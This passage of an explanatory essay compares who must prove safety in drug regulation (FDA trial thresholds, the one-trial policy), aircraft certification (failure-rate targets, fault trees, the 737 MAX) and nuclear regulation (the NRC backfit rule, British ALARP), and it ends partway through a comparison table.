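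An authority that wrongly withdraws a medicine may also not have to compensate the company. Artegodan later claimed compensation, but Salvatore (2017) reports in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* that the unlawfulness of the order was not enough by itself for the claim to succeed.

### Dietary supplements

American law puts almost the whole burden of proof on the government when a company sells a product as a dietary supplement. Under a 1994 amendment to the U.S. Code, the government must prove in court that the supplement presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. It must prove "each element", and the judge decides the matter afresh, without the deference that courts give FDA when it refuses a drug.

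A stricter rule applies to new ingredients. A supplement is unlawful if there is too little information to give reasonable assurance that the new ingredient is safe. This resembles the drug rule, except that the government still has to prove that the information is inadequate.

Peter Barton Hutt, a food and drug lawyer cited in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C*, points out that the government carries the same burden for ordinary food. That makes sense for foods that people have eaten for centuries, but less sense for a concentrated extract that has a short history and may be as potent as a medicine. Which rule applies depends largely on what the seller claims. A company that claims to treat a disease must prove it before selling, while one that makes vaguer claims about the same substance may be able to sell without that proof.

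### How strict should a drug trial be?

Under FDA's usual test for effectiveness, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, whether the drug is for a mild condition or a fatal one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed false approvals against false refusals to work out what this figure should be for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

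An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a working drug fails. Let *c*₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm from rejecting one that works. If a candidate drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

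½ × α × *c*₁ + ½ × β × *c*₂.

The model also counts the harm from the trial itself, since some participants take a drug that doesn't work and everyone else waits longer for one that does. It then finds the threshold and number of participants that minimize the total harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the two harms from national health statistics. They measured a disease's severity by adding its deaths to the years that people live with disability because of it, then dividing by the sum of its deaths and the number of people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment in general score 0.07, which they used as *c*₁ for every drug. By this measure, rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while rejecting a working drug for prostate cancer is slightly less bad than approving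 a useless one.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The final version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. For 22 of the diseases, the model recommends a larger trial than the conventional one, which needs 1,345 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the same effect.

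At the pancreatic cancer threshold, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless if half of all candidates worked. That may be acceptable for patients who have almost nothing else to try. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumption that half work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% of candidates worked, the best threshold would rise to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. If 40% worked, the same formulas would give a threshold of roughly 17%. FDA has begun to say how companies may use such prior probabilities. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's treatment of them as information from before the study rather than as personal belief. Anyone applying this method to pancreatic cancer would still have to justify assuming 40% rather than 60%.

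The model also assumes that a candidate drug either has one fixed benefit or has side effects and no benefit, so it cannot represent a drug like lecanemab, which works but occasionally kills. Its value for *c*₁ is an average over all medical care, but a new drug might be far more toxic than average or have a rare side effect that the trial is too small to reveal.

Companies also respond to the threshold, and the model does not include this response. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a late-stage trial costs $200 million. At that cost, a company indifferent to risk could expect to profit from testing a drug it believed useless if approval would bring in more than $8 billion, because one in 40 trials of useless drugs succeeds by luck. The paper suggests that FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs, which is a different criterion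 from disease severity.

### Drug lag and the harms prevented

Since the 1970s, critics of the 1962 amendments have complained of a "drug lag", meaning that useful medicines reach American patients late, or that nobody develops them at all because the proof costs too much. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market organisation, uses the Isakov study to support this complaint. It argues that the study understates the harm done by strict standards because it takes the supply of candidate drugs as given, whereas larger trials cost more and leave fewer drugs to test. Another familiar argument is that officials have more incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a good one, because they will hear from the harmful drug's victims, while people who die because a good drug came late rarely know the reason.

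Defenders of the system usually reply by citing thalidomide, a powerful example of harm that a regulator prevented. Kelsey stopped the drug under the 1938 Act, on grounds of safety. Her success supports review before sale and changing the default under which the drug could have gone on sale if the regulator had not acted within sixty days. It provides little evidence on whether to require proof that a drug works, the part of the 1962 amendments that drug-lag critics most often attack.

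The appetite suppressants are a better argument for that requirement, because a regulator without evidence of benefit has nothing to weigh the residual risk against. A small risk of fatal lung disease may be acceptable in a drug that extends the lives of severely obese patients, but not in one that reduces weight by three kilograms for a few months.

Nobody can directly weigh the harm that refused drugs would have done against the benefits of cures that nobody developed, because neither occurred. The argument for varying the standard of proof by disease seems stronger than the argument for lowering it for all diseases, because on Isakov and colleagues' own figures, lowering it would be a mistake for diabetes and breast cancer.

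### One trial instead of two

FDA has recently moved towards the critics' position on how much evidence it requires. Since 1997 the statute has allowed approval on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", but FDA traditionally asked for two trials in most cases. In February 2026 FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biological products centre, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) allows the confirmatory evidence to come from a second trial, animal models, knowledge of how the drug works, related drugs or patient records.

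The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial, the main trial on which approval rests, and that FDA may still ask for two. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the change as a shift in policy and not in the agency's legal authority.

If two independent trials each have a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, both will pass it only once in 1,600 times, compared with once in 40 for a single trial. A two-trial rule was therefore much stricter than the standard that Isakov and colleagues examined. In an interview quoted in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, Makary argued that one trial can have the same statistical power as two. But power is the chance of detecting a drug that works, and a single trial would also need a much stricter threshold to match the old protection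 against useless ones. Even then, it could not show whether another team, at other hospitals, would get the same result. The confirmatory evidence has to make up for that lack of replication, and an animal model is much weaker support than a second trial.

FDA's revised draft guidance followed in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists what the agency will consider, including how persuasive the trial is, how serious the disease is, whether patients have other options, and whether a second trial would be ethical and practicable. This lets the strictness of the evidence standard vary with the disease, as Isakov and colleagues wanted, but the guidance does not use their numbers.

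*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that some former senior FDA officials were unhappy with how the agency developed and announced the policy. A critic quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* called the policy inconsistent with recent refusals in which FDA had asked for more evidence.

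### Publishing the reasons for refusal

Outsiders can check that complaint only if they can read the refusals. FDA explains a refusal to the company in a "complete response letter". For a long time, it usually published the letter only if it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account of what was wrong.

In July 2025 FDA put more than 200 of these letters into a public database. This added little because, as *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) pointed out, all of them concerned products that FDA had later approved, and most were already public. The larger change came that September, when FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

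This duty to explain falls on the regulator, but it also affects companies. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns them that investors can now compare their statements with FDA's reasons and may sue over the differences. A company that has failed to prove its drug effective will find it harder to describe the problem as a formality.

FDA adopted the publication of complete response letters as a policy, so it can also suspend it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset* counts 458 letters in the database in August 2026 but also mentions a pause in real-time publication. RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* reports that one lawyer doubts prompt release is compatible with FDA's own disclosure rules.

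European regulators have a firmer duty to give reasons, because courts enforce it. In *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance said that judges may not replace the scientific committee's assessment with their own, but may check that its opinion sets out a comprehensible link between the evidence and the conclusion. If the committee departs significantly from expert reports a company submitted, it must explain why, and this duty is strictest where the science is uncertain. An inadequately reasoned opinion can make the decision based on it unlawful.

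## Showing compliance with a failure-rate target in aviation

Whereas a drug company can observe the effects of its product in a few thousand patients, an aircraft manufacturer has to show that certain failures, which would kill everyone on board, are so rare that no test programme could be expected to produce one. Aviation law still requires proof before use, but much of the proof consists of calculation, engineering judgment and records of how the manufacturer worked.

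### How a design gets its certificate

An aircraft design is approved through a type certificate. In the United States, Part 21 of the aviation regulations, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, sets out the procedure. The manufacturer applies with drawings and preliminary data, and the design must normally meet the requirements in force on the application date. An application for an airliner lasts five years, so a project that takes longer may have to meet newer rules.

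The manufacturer must then do all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, show the FAA how the design meets each requirement, and sign a statement that it does. The FAA may make its own inspections and flight tests. The manufacturer is entitled to a certificate if the FAA finds that the design meets the requirements and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". The manufacturer bears the burden of persuasion because approval depends on these findings. Grandey's point about the wording of reactor licences implies this. The FAA can also refuse an aircraft that meets every written requirement if it does not find the design free of unsafe features.

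A manufacturer that changes an approved design needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967.

EASA has its own specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25. A manufacturer that wants approval from both EASA and the FAA must satisfy both sets of rules or obtain an exception. For this reason, nearly all the organisations that commented on the rule changes described in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) asked the FAA to stay closer to the European text.

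### Severity classes and their targets

The main rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its European counterpart is CS 25.1309. The manufacturer must identify how its systems could fail and judge how bad the effects of each failure would be. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Legal term for the permitted frequency | Guideline per flight hour |
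|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

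The regulation states its targets only in words, such as "extremely improbable", which describes a failure that nobody expects to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers come from guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which manufacturers may follow or replace with another method that the agency accepts. The regulation also says that a single fault must not cause a catastrophic failure. With narrow exceptions, engineers have to assume that any one part will fail, however reliable it is.

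Drawing the lines between classes requires a judgment about acceptable risk. During the 2024 revision, Canada's regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would have departed from its long-standing practice and from the European definition. Its guidance treats two deaths as "multiple", so a failure that would kill one passenger is allowed to be a hundred times as frequent as one that would kill two.

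### Where one in a billion comes from

The target for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that system design should cause a severe accident in a new aircraft no more than once in 10 million flight hours.

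Nobody could check a design against that total without first analysing every system on the aircraft together, which the officials found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is the weakest part of the derivation. An older European guidance document, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, states that it is an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its total risk is three times what the officials intended.

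Even with 100 failure conditions, the limit is less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours. A single condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 6% chance of occurring in the life of that fleet, so it is reasonable not to expect it. A hundred such conditions would together cause about six accidents.

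The FAA does not regard the numbers as accident-rate goals. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed under the whole body of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a good reason to keep the rules, but it is weak evidence that this particular number is right, since the ban on single faults may have prevented more accidents than the numerical target did. New kinds of aircraft have no comparable service history to justify the number, yet according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

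### A fault tree, worked through

Engineers often draw a fault tree to calculate how often a catastrophic failure might occur. They put the catastrophe at the top and work down to the smaller failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of several rare failures if any one of them would be enough to cause it, and multiply the probabilities if several failures must happen together.

The FAA gives an example with seven combinations of failures, for an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. It identifies the parts only by codes, but one combination could be a main pump and its standby. The main pump fails once in 10 million hours, and the crew notices immediately. The standby fails four times in a million hours, but its failure is latent, meaning that nobody notices until a mechanic checks the pump, which happens every 1,000 hours.

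- The chance that the main pump fails during a flight is 2.5 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.00000025.
- The chance that the standby has already failed, just before a check, is 4 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.004.
- The chance of both is 0.00000025 × 0.004, or one in a billion per flight.

The other six combinations add about 1.2 in a billion, for a total of 2.2 in a billion per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so the design meets the target.

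A system that meets the failure-rate target may still not comply, because the regulation also limits latent failures. EASA introduced these limits in 2020 and the FAA in 2024. Before 2024, as the FAA acknowledged, American rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that could fly with a hidden fault and be one further failure away from disaster.

Under one of these limits, the latent failures that could combine with a given visible failure must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The standby pump's probability of latent failure is 4 in 1,000. Checking the pump every 250 hours would reduce this to 1 in 1,000, but the manufacturer must first try to eliminate the latent failure by design. If the check is still needed, it becomes a mandatory maintenance task. The residual risk then depends partly on the airline, just as a lift's residual risk depends partly on its owner.

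The other limit assumes that the latent failure has already happened, and requires the remaining protection to fail no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Elsewhere in the example, one latent failure leaves the aircraft exposed to either of two visible failures, which together occur three times in 100,000 hours and so exceed the limit. More frequent checks would not help, because the limit assumes the latent failure is already present. The manufacturer would need more reliable parts or another layer of protection.

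Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that share a contaminated fluid supply may fail together, and the true risk could be thousands of times higher than calculated. The FAA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by counting any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. If there is too little data to validate an important assumption, the manufacturer should make the design or the analysis more conservative, or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

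### Software and the meaning of proof

Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from past breakdowns because pumps wear out and break. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and has the same effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Measuring a rate of one in a billion directly would take billions of hours of testing. Engineers can't rely on exhaustive testing either because, as the FAA explains, it may be impossible to list all the states that a complex system can be in.

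Authorities instead accept evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the software. The standard method is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Europe has an identical standard. DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, level C has 62, level D has 26 and level E has none. Developers must, for example, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

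The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and slow with its wheels up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and a single test in which all three conditions are true could do that. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

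None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C warns readers not to infer one from a level. In this part of aviation, proof means showing that the developer followed a demanding method. Nobody has shown by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, though it is reasonable to expect more careful checking to leave fewer dangerous mistakes. The method also mainly compares software with its requirements, so if the requirements are wrong, a program can satisfy them and still be dangerous.

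### When the written test does not fit

New designs often have features that the existing rules do not cover. If the FAA finds its standards inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", it writes special conditions for that product. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. Daleo (2026) reports a recent example in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*. The proposed conditions cover the runway distances the system may use, allowing for variation in the speed at which the nose lifts.

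With special conditions, the regulator writes a new test that the manufacturer must pass. A manufacturer may also fall short of an existing requirement and argue that something else in the design makes up for it. Under the procedure in the eCFR, the FAA can still issue the certificate if it finds that the compensating factors "provide an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer is then in much the same position as the installer of a ropeless lift. It has to argue for its own design, but the requirement it missed is a standard for judging that argument.

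Some of these exceptions later become ordinary rules. In 2024 the FAA adopted a regulation on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, based largely on special conditions it had been applying for more than twenty years. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, reports a proposal to turn other frequently used approvals into general rules too. Manufacturers know in advance what they will have to show under a general rule, while special conditions let the regulator learn from several designs before setting a standard requirement.

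### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved a flight control function called MCAS. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, the software followed its specification and pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots eventually lost control.

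Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That class permits about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours and is exempt from the ban on single faults. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, which the US National Transportation Safety Board examined in September 2019. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, correct the tail's position and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. It had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault behind it, which also set off several other alarms in the accidents. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. In a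 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic.

A wrong assumption about pilots can do so much damage because the analysis assigns no probability to their errors. The FAA still considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible. If the crew can recognise the warning and the necessary action is not too much work, the manufacturer may assume the crew will succeed. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, as the "major" class permits, and one crew in a hundred responds too late to prevent a crash. The aircraft would then crash from this cause once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

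The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the review. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, and Boeing had about 1,500 such employees. The FAA at first kept more of the MAX work for itself, then handed most of it to them, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Meanwhile, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff had difficulty seeing the changes' overall effect.

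Boeing had the burden of persuasion throughout, but that burden is a much weaker safeguard when the people who need persuading work for the same company. Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA could never employ enough specialists to check every detail, and that flying became far safer during the decades when it delegated. Both points are fair, but they support delegating routine findings more strongly than delegating a judgment on which the whole classification depends. Delegation was also not the only problem. In a 2021 settlement of a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training MAX pilots would need.

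Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related findings. It also approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and must protect them from interference by their managers.

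The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, and the agency's 2024 guidance puts this requirement into effect. Under the guidance, manufacturers should verify, with the help of pilots and human factors specialists, that crews will recognise a warning and can act in time. If crews may not respond as expected, the manufacturer should consider what would happen and which tasks or systems need to change. These steps directly address the mistake in the MCAS assessment, but the FAA still has no number to compare with the failure-rate target when it decides whether a pilot's response is good enough.

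The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that, after an eight-month review, the agency again lets Boeing certify that newly built 737 MAX and 787 jets are airworthy. These certificates apply to individual aircraft as they leave the factory, not to the approval of the design.

### Machine-learning components

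Machine learning undermines the method authorities use for software. A developer can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement. A neural network that recognises runways may contain millions of numbers set during training, and no one can trace any single one to a requirement. The code that runs the network may be short and have few branches, so tests could exercise all of it without showing whether the network would recognise a snow-covered runway.

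EASA (2026) described this problem in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA responds by requiring more evidence, and does not accept a lower level of safety because a system uses AI. The developer should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, test how the system copes with abnormal conditions, and monitor its performance in service. EASA calls the training part "learning assurance". A research project described in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* looked for practical ways to show that data are representative, that a model works on cases outside its training data, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

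EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that works with people under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for the first two levels. These cover systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a further proposal would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

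In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, because a test-based approval can remain valid for a system that has stopped learning, while one that is still learning may change after the tests. The agency proposes to start with lower-risk uses and extend existing methods as it gains experience.

A network that misreads one image in 10,000 may be impressive, but it would fall far short of the target for catastrophic failures if any error could cause a crash. The most plausible way to meet the target at present is to limit what the network can do, or to have a conventional system or a pilot check it. A pilot is a safeguard only if they can realistically carry out the check. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human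 role will work in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

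## Who must justify leaving a nuclear risk unreduced

An aircraft manufacturer that meets every requirement gets its certificate and does not have to explain why it didn't make the design safer still. Whether a design could be safer matters more in nuclear regulation, because a reactor may run for 60 years while engineers keep finding ways to improve it. When someone proposes another safety feature for a plant that already meets the minimum standard, American law generally makes the regulator's staff show that the feature is worth its cost, while British law makes the operator show, to justify leaving it out, that the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

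### The American minimum

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a nuclear plant must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Neither Congress nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined adequate protection numerically. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe, but it can demand more if it learns of a gap in the regulations.

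An applicant for a licence has to give "reasonable assurance" that it can meet this standard. If someone contests the application at a hearing, the applicant bears the burden of persuasion. NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A separate rule for certain hearings about spent fuel, NRC's *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2004), more explicitly assigns the applicant the "risk of non-persuasion" and requires whoever asked for the hearing to show first that there should be one. Opponents of a reactor must also take the first step by filing a specific objection, called a contention, supported by facts or expert opinion. Pesticide law divides the burdens in much the same way.

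At a hearing, the applicant has to show "reasonable assurance" only by a preponderance of the evidence, which is the ordinary civil standard, although the phrase sounds stricter. Opponents of a longer licence for the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey argued that it should mean 95% confidence. The NRC replied in 2009 that it does not correspond to any percentage, and depends on technical judgment and compliance with the regulations. Many of the regulations have safety margins built in, so an applicant who shows that a plant probably complies with a cautious rule may have shown with much greater confidence that the plant is safe.

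### The backfit rule

Once a nuclear plant is approved, the burden of proof shifts from its operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A new safety requirement imposed on an approved plant is called a backfit. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued many backfits, and operators complained that its staff did not weigh the costs. The NRC adopted a stricter rule for issuing them in 1985 and rewrote it in 1988.

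Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC may impose a backfit only if it finds that the change would bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and that this increase justifies the cost. Its staff must first write an analysis covering how the change would affect accident risk and workers' radiation exposure, what it would cost to install and maintain, and how long the plant would have to shut down. They also consider whether it would make the plant more complicated, since an extra system can create new problems. The rule covers new interpretations of old requirements too, so an inspector cannot avoid the analysis by reading an existing regulation more strictly.

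There are three exceptions. The staff need no cost analysis if a change brings a plant into compliance with its licence, NRC rules or the operator's own written commitments, if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if the NRC is redefining adequate protection. The staff must still document why an exception applies, and cost may then influence only the choice between ways of reaching the required level. The NRC's 1990 guidelines describe backfitting as an inherent part of regulation, so the rule was never meant to prevent changes to plants after they were built.

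The exceptions stem largely from *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, in which a group of scientists campaigning on nuclear safety challenged the 1985 rule. That rule could be read as letting the NRC consider cost in every backfit decision, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1987. The court held that under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may do so when going beyond adequate protection. The judges accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

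The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again over the 1988 version. It objected that the NRC had still not defined adequate protection, so the agency could consider cost without saying so by calling a necessary measure an optional improvement. The court upheld the rule in 1989 and let the NRC judge adequacy case by case.

The objection was sound because the label determines who has to justify what. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators in case they lost all power. It classed this as necessary for adequate protection, so nobody had to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. Its staff also recommended filters for the vents of about thirty older reactors, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure during an accident. The staff classed the filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection, so they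 had to justify the cost. The benefits they calculated were too small to do so, and they relied instead on advantages that were harder to measure, such as another layer of defence. The commissioners did not order the filters in 2013 and dropped a possible rule requiring them in 2015. Several European countries have had such filters for decades.

### The safety goals of 1986

In 1986 the NRC published a policy that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and that the total risk to society from nuclear plants should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity.

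Two numerical goals make this more specific. For the average person within a mile of the site, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so this goal allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Cancer killed about 2 Americans in 1,000 each year, so this goal allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 500,000.

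The goals are separate from the legal minimum, so a plant can provide adequate protection without meeting them, and meeting them does not guarantee that it complies with every regulation. The staff mainly use the goals to decide whether a backfit would be a "substantial" improvement. For this they use a more convenient measure, the chance of damage to the reactor's core, which should be below about 1 in 10,000 a year. They ordinarily drop a proposal that would reduce this chance by less than 1 in 100,000 a year, so the goals also limit how much more safety they ask for.

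### The British duty to keep reducing risk

In Britain, an operator that has met the minimum must still go on reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to support every roadway in every mine.

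The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. The Board had to justify leaving this roadway unsupported, and the cost of treating all the others was not a justification. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk unreduced only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". An owner therefore has to spend more than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify, although the court did not specify how much more.

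In 1992 HSE set numerical tolerability limits for its three regions of risk, and this weighing applies to the middle one. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce. HSE proposed a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for people near a new nuclear power station. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable and the operator does not usually need a detailed calculation.

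No statute sets a number for gross disproportion. HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry suggested that a measure to protect workers might be required even if it cost up to three times its benefit. For the public, the suggested factor was about two when the risk was low and about ten when it was high. Inspectors still use these figures as a starting point, but they usually check first whether the operator follows "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that the industry and its regulators already recognise as suitable. An operator can rarely use a cost calculation to justify omitting a precaution that every similar plant has taken.

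Nuclear operators usually make this argument to ONR in a safety case. If a dispute reaches a criminal court, the prosecution must show that the defendant exposed people to a risk. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the defendant must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means "more likely than not".

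Criminal law rarely makes the accused prove innocence. In *R v Davies* (2002), the owner of a plant-hire business, convicted after a fatal accident, argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal disagreed because Davies had chosen to run a business that could endanger people, the offence was regulatory, and the defendant was the one who knew what precautions were available and why nobody had taken them. The court also relied on the absence of a prison sentence for the offence. In 2008 Parliament made prison available for most offences under the Act, so that reason is weaker now. The point about knowledge still seems right, especially for a nuclear operator, who may be the only one with detailed information about the plant.

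The European Commission challenged the duty as too lenient. In case C-127/05, it argued that an EU directive made employers responsible for any harm at work except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances, and that Britain's phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" unlawfully let them avoid some of that responsibility. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission, which bore the burden of proof, had not shown that the British wording fell short of what the directive required.

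### One modification under both rules

Suppose that an accident at a plant would kill ten people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A modification costing £1 million would reduce this to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected number of deaths averted is

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 × 20 = 0.018.

British officials take the value of preventing a death mainly from the Department for Transport, whose figure is now somewhat above £2 million. Rounding this up generously to £2.5 million gives a benefit of 0.018 × £2.5 million = £45,000, and the modification costs about 22 times as much.

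The right disproportion factor depends on who would die. If the same ten neighbours would die in any such accident, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit of tolerability, and a factor of about ten would be appropriate. If the accident would kill ten of 1,000 residents at random, each resident faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and a factor of two is more suitable. HSE has also suggested doubling the value of preventing a death from cancer, because people particularly dread it.

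The American figure for the same benefit is larger. NRC guidance from 2022 uses $9 million per prevented death at 2014 prices, very roughly £9 million today. But the backfit rule has no disproportion factor, and the staff have to show that the benefits justify the costs.

| Rule and assumptions | Spending the averted deaths would justify | Is the £1 million modification required? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, factor of 2 | £90,000 | No |
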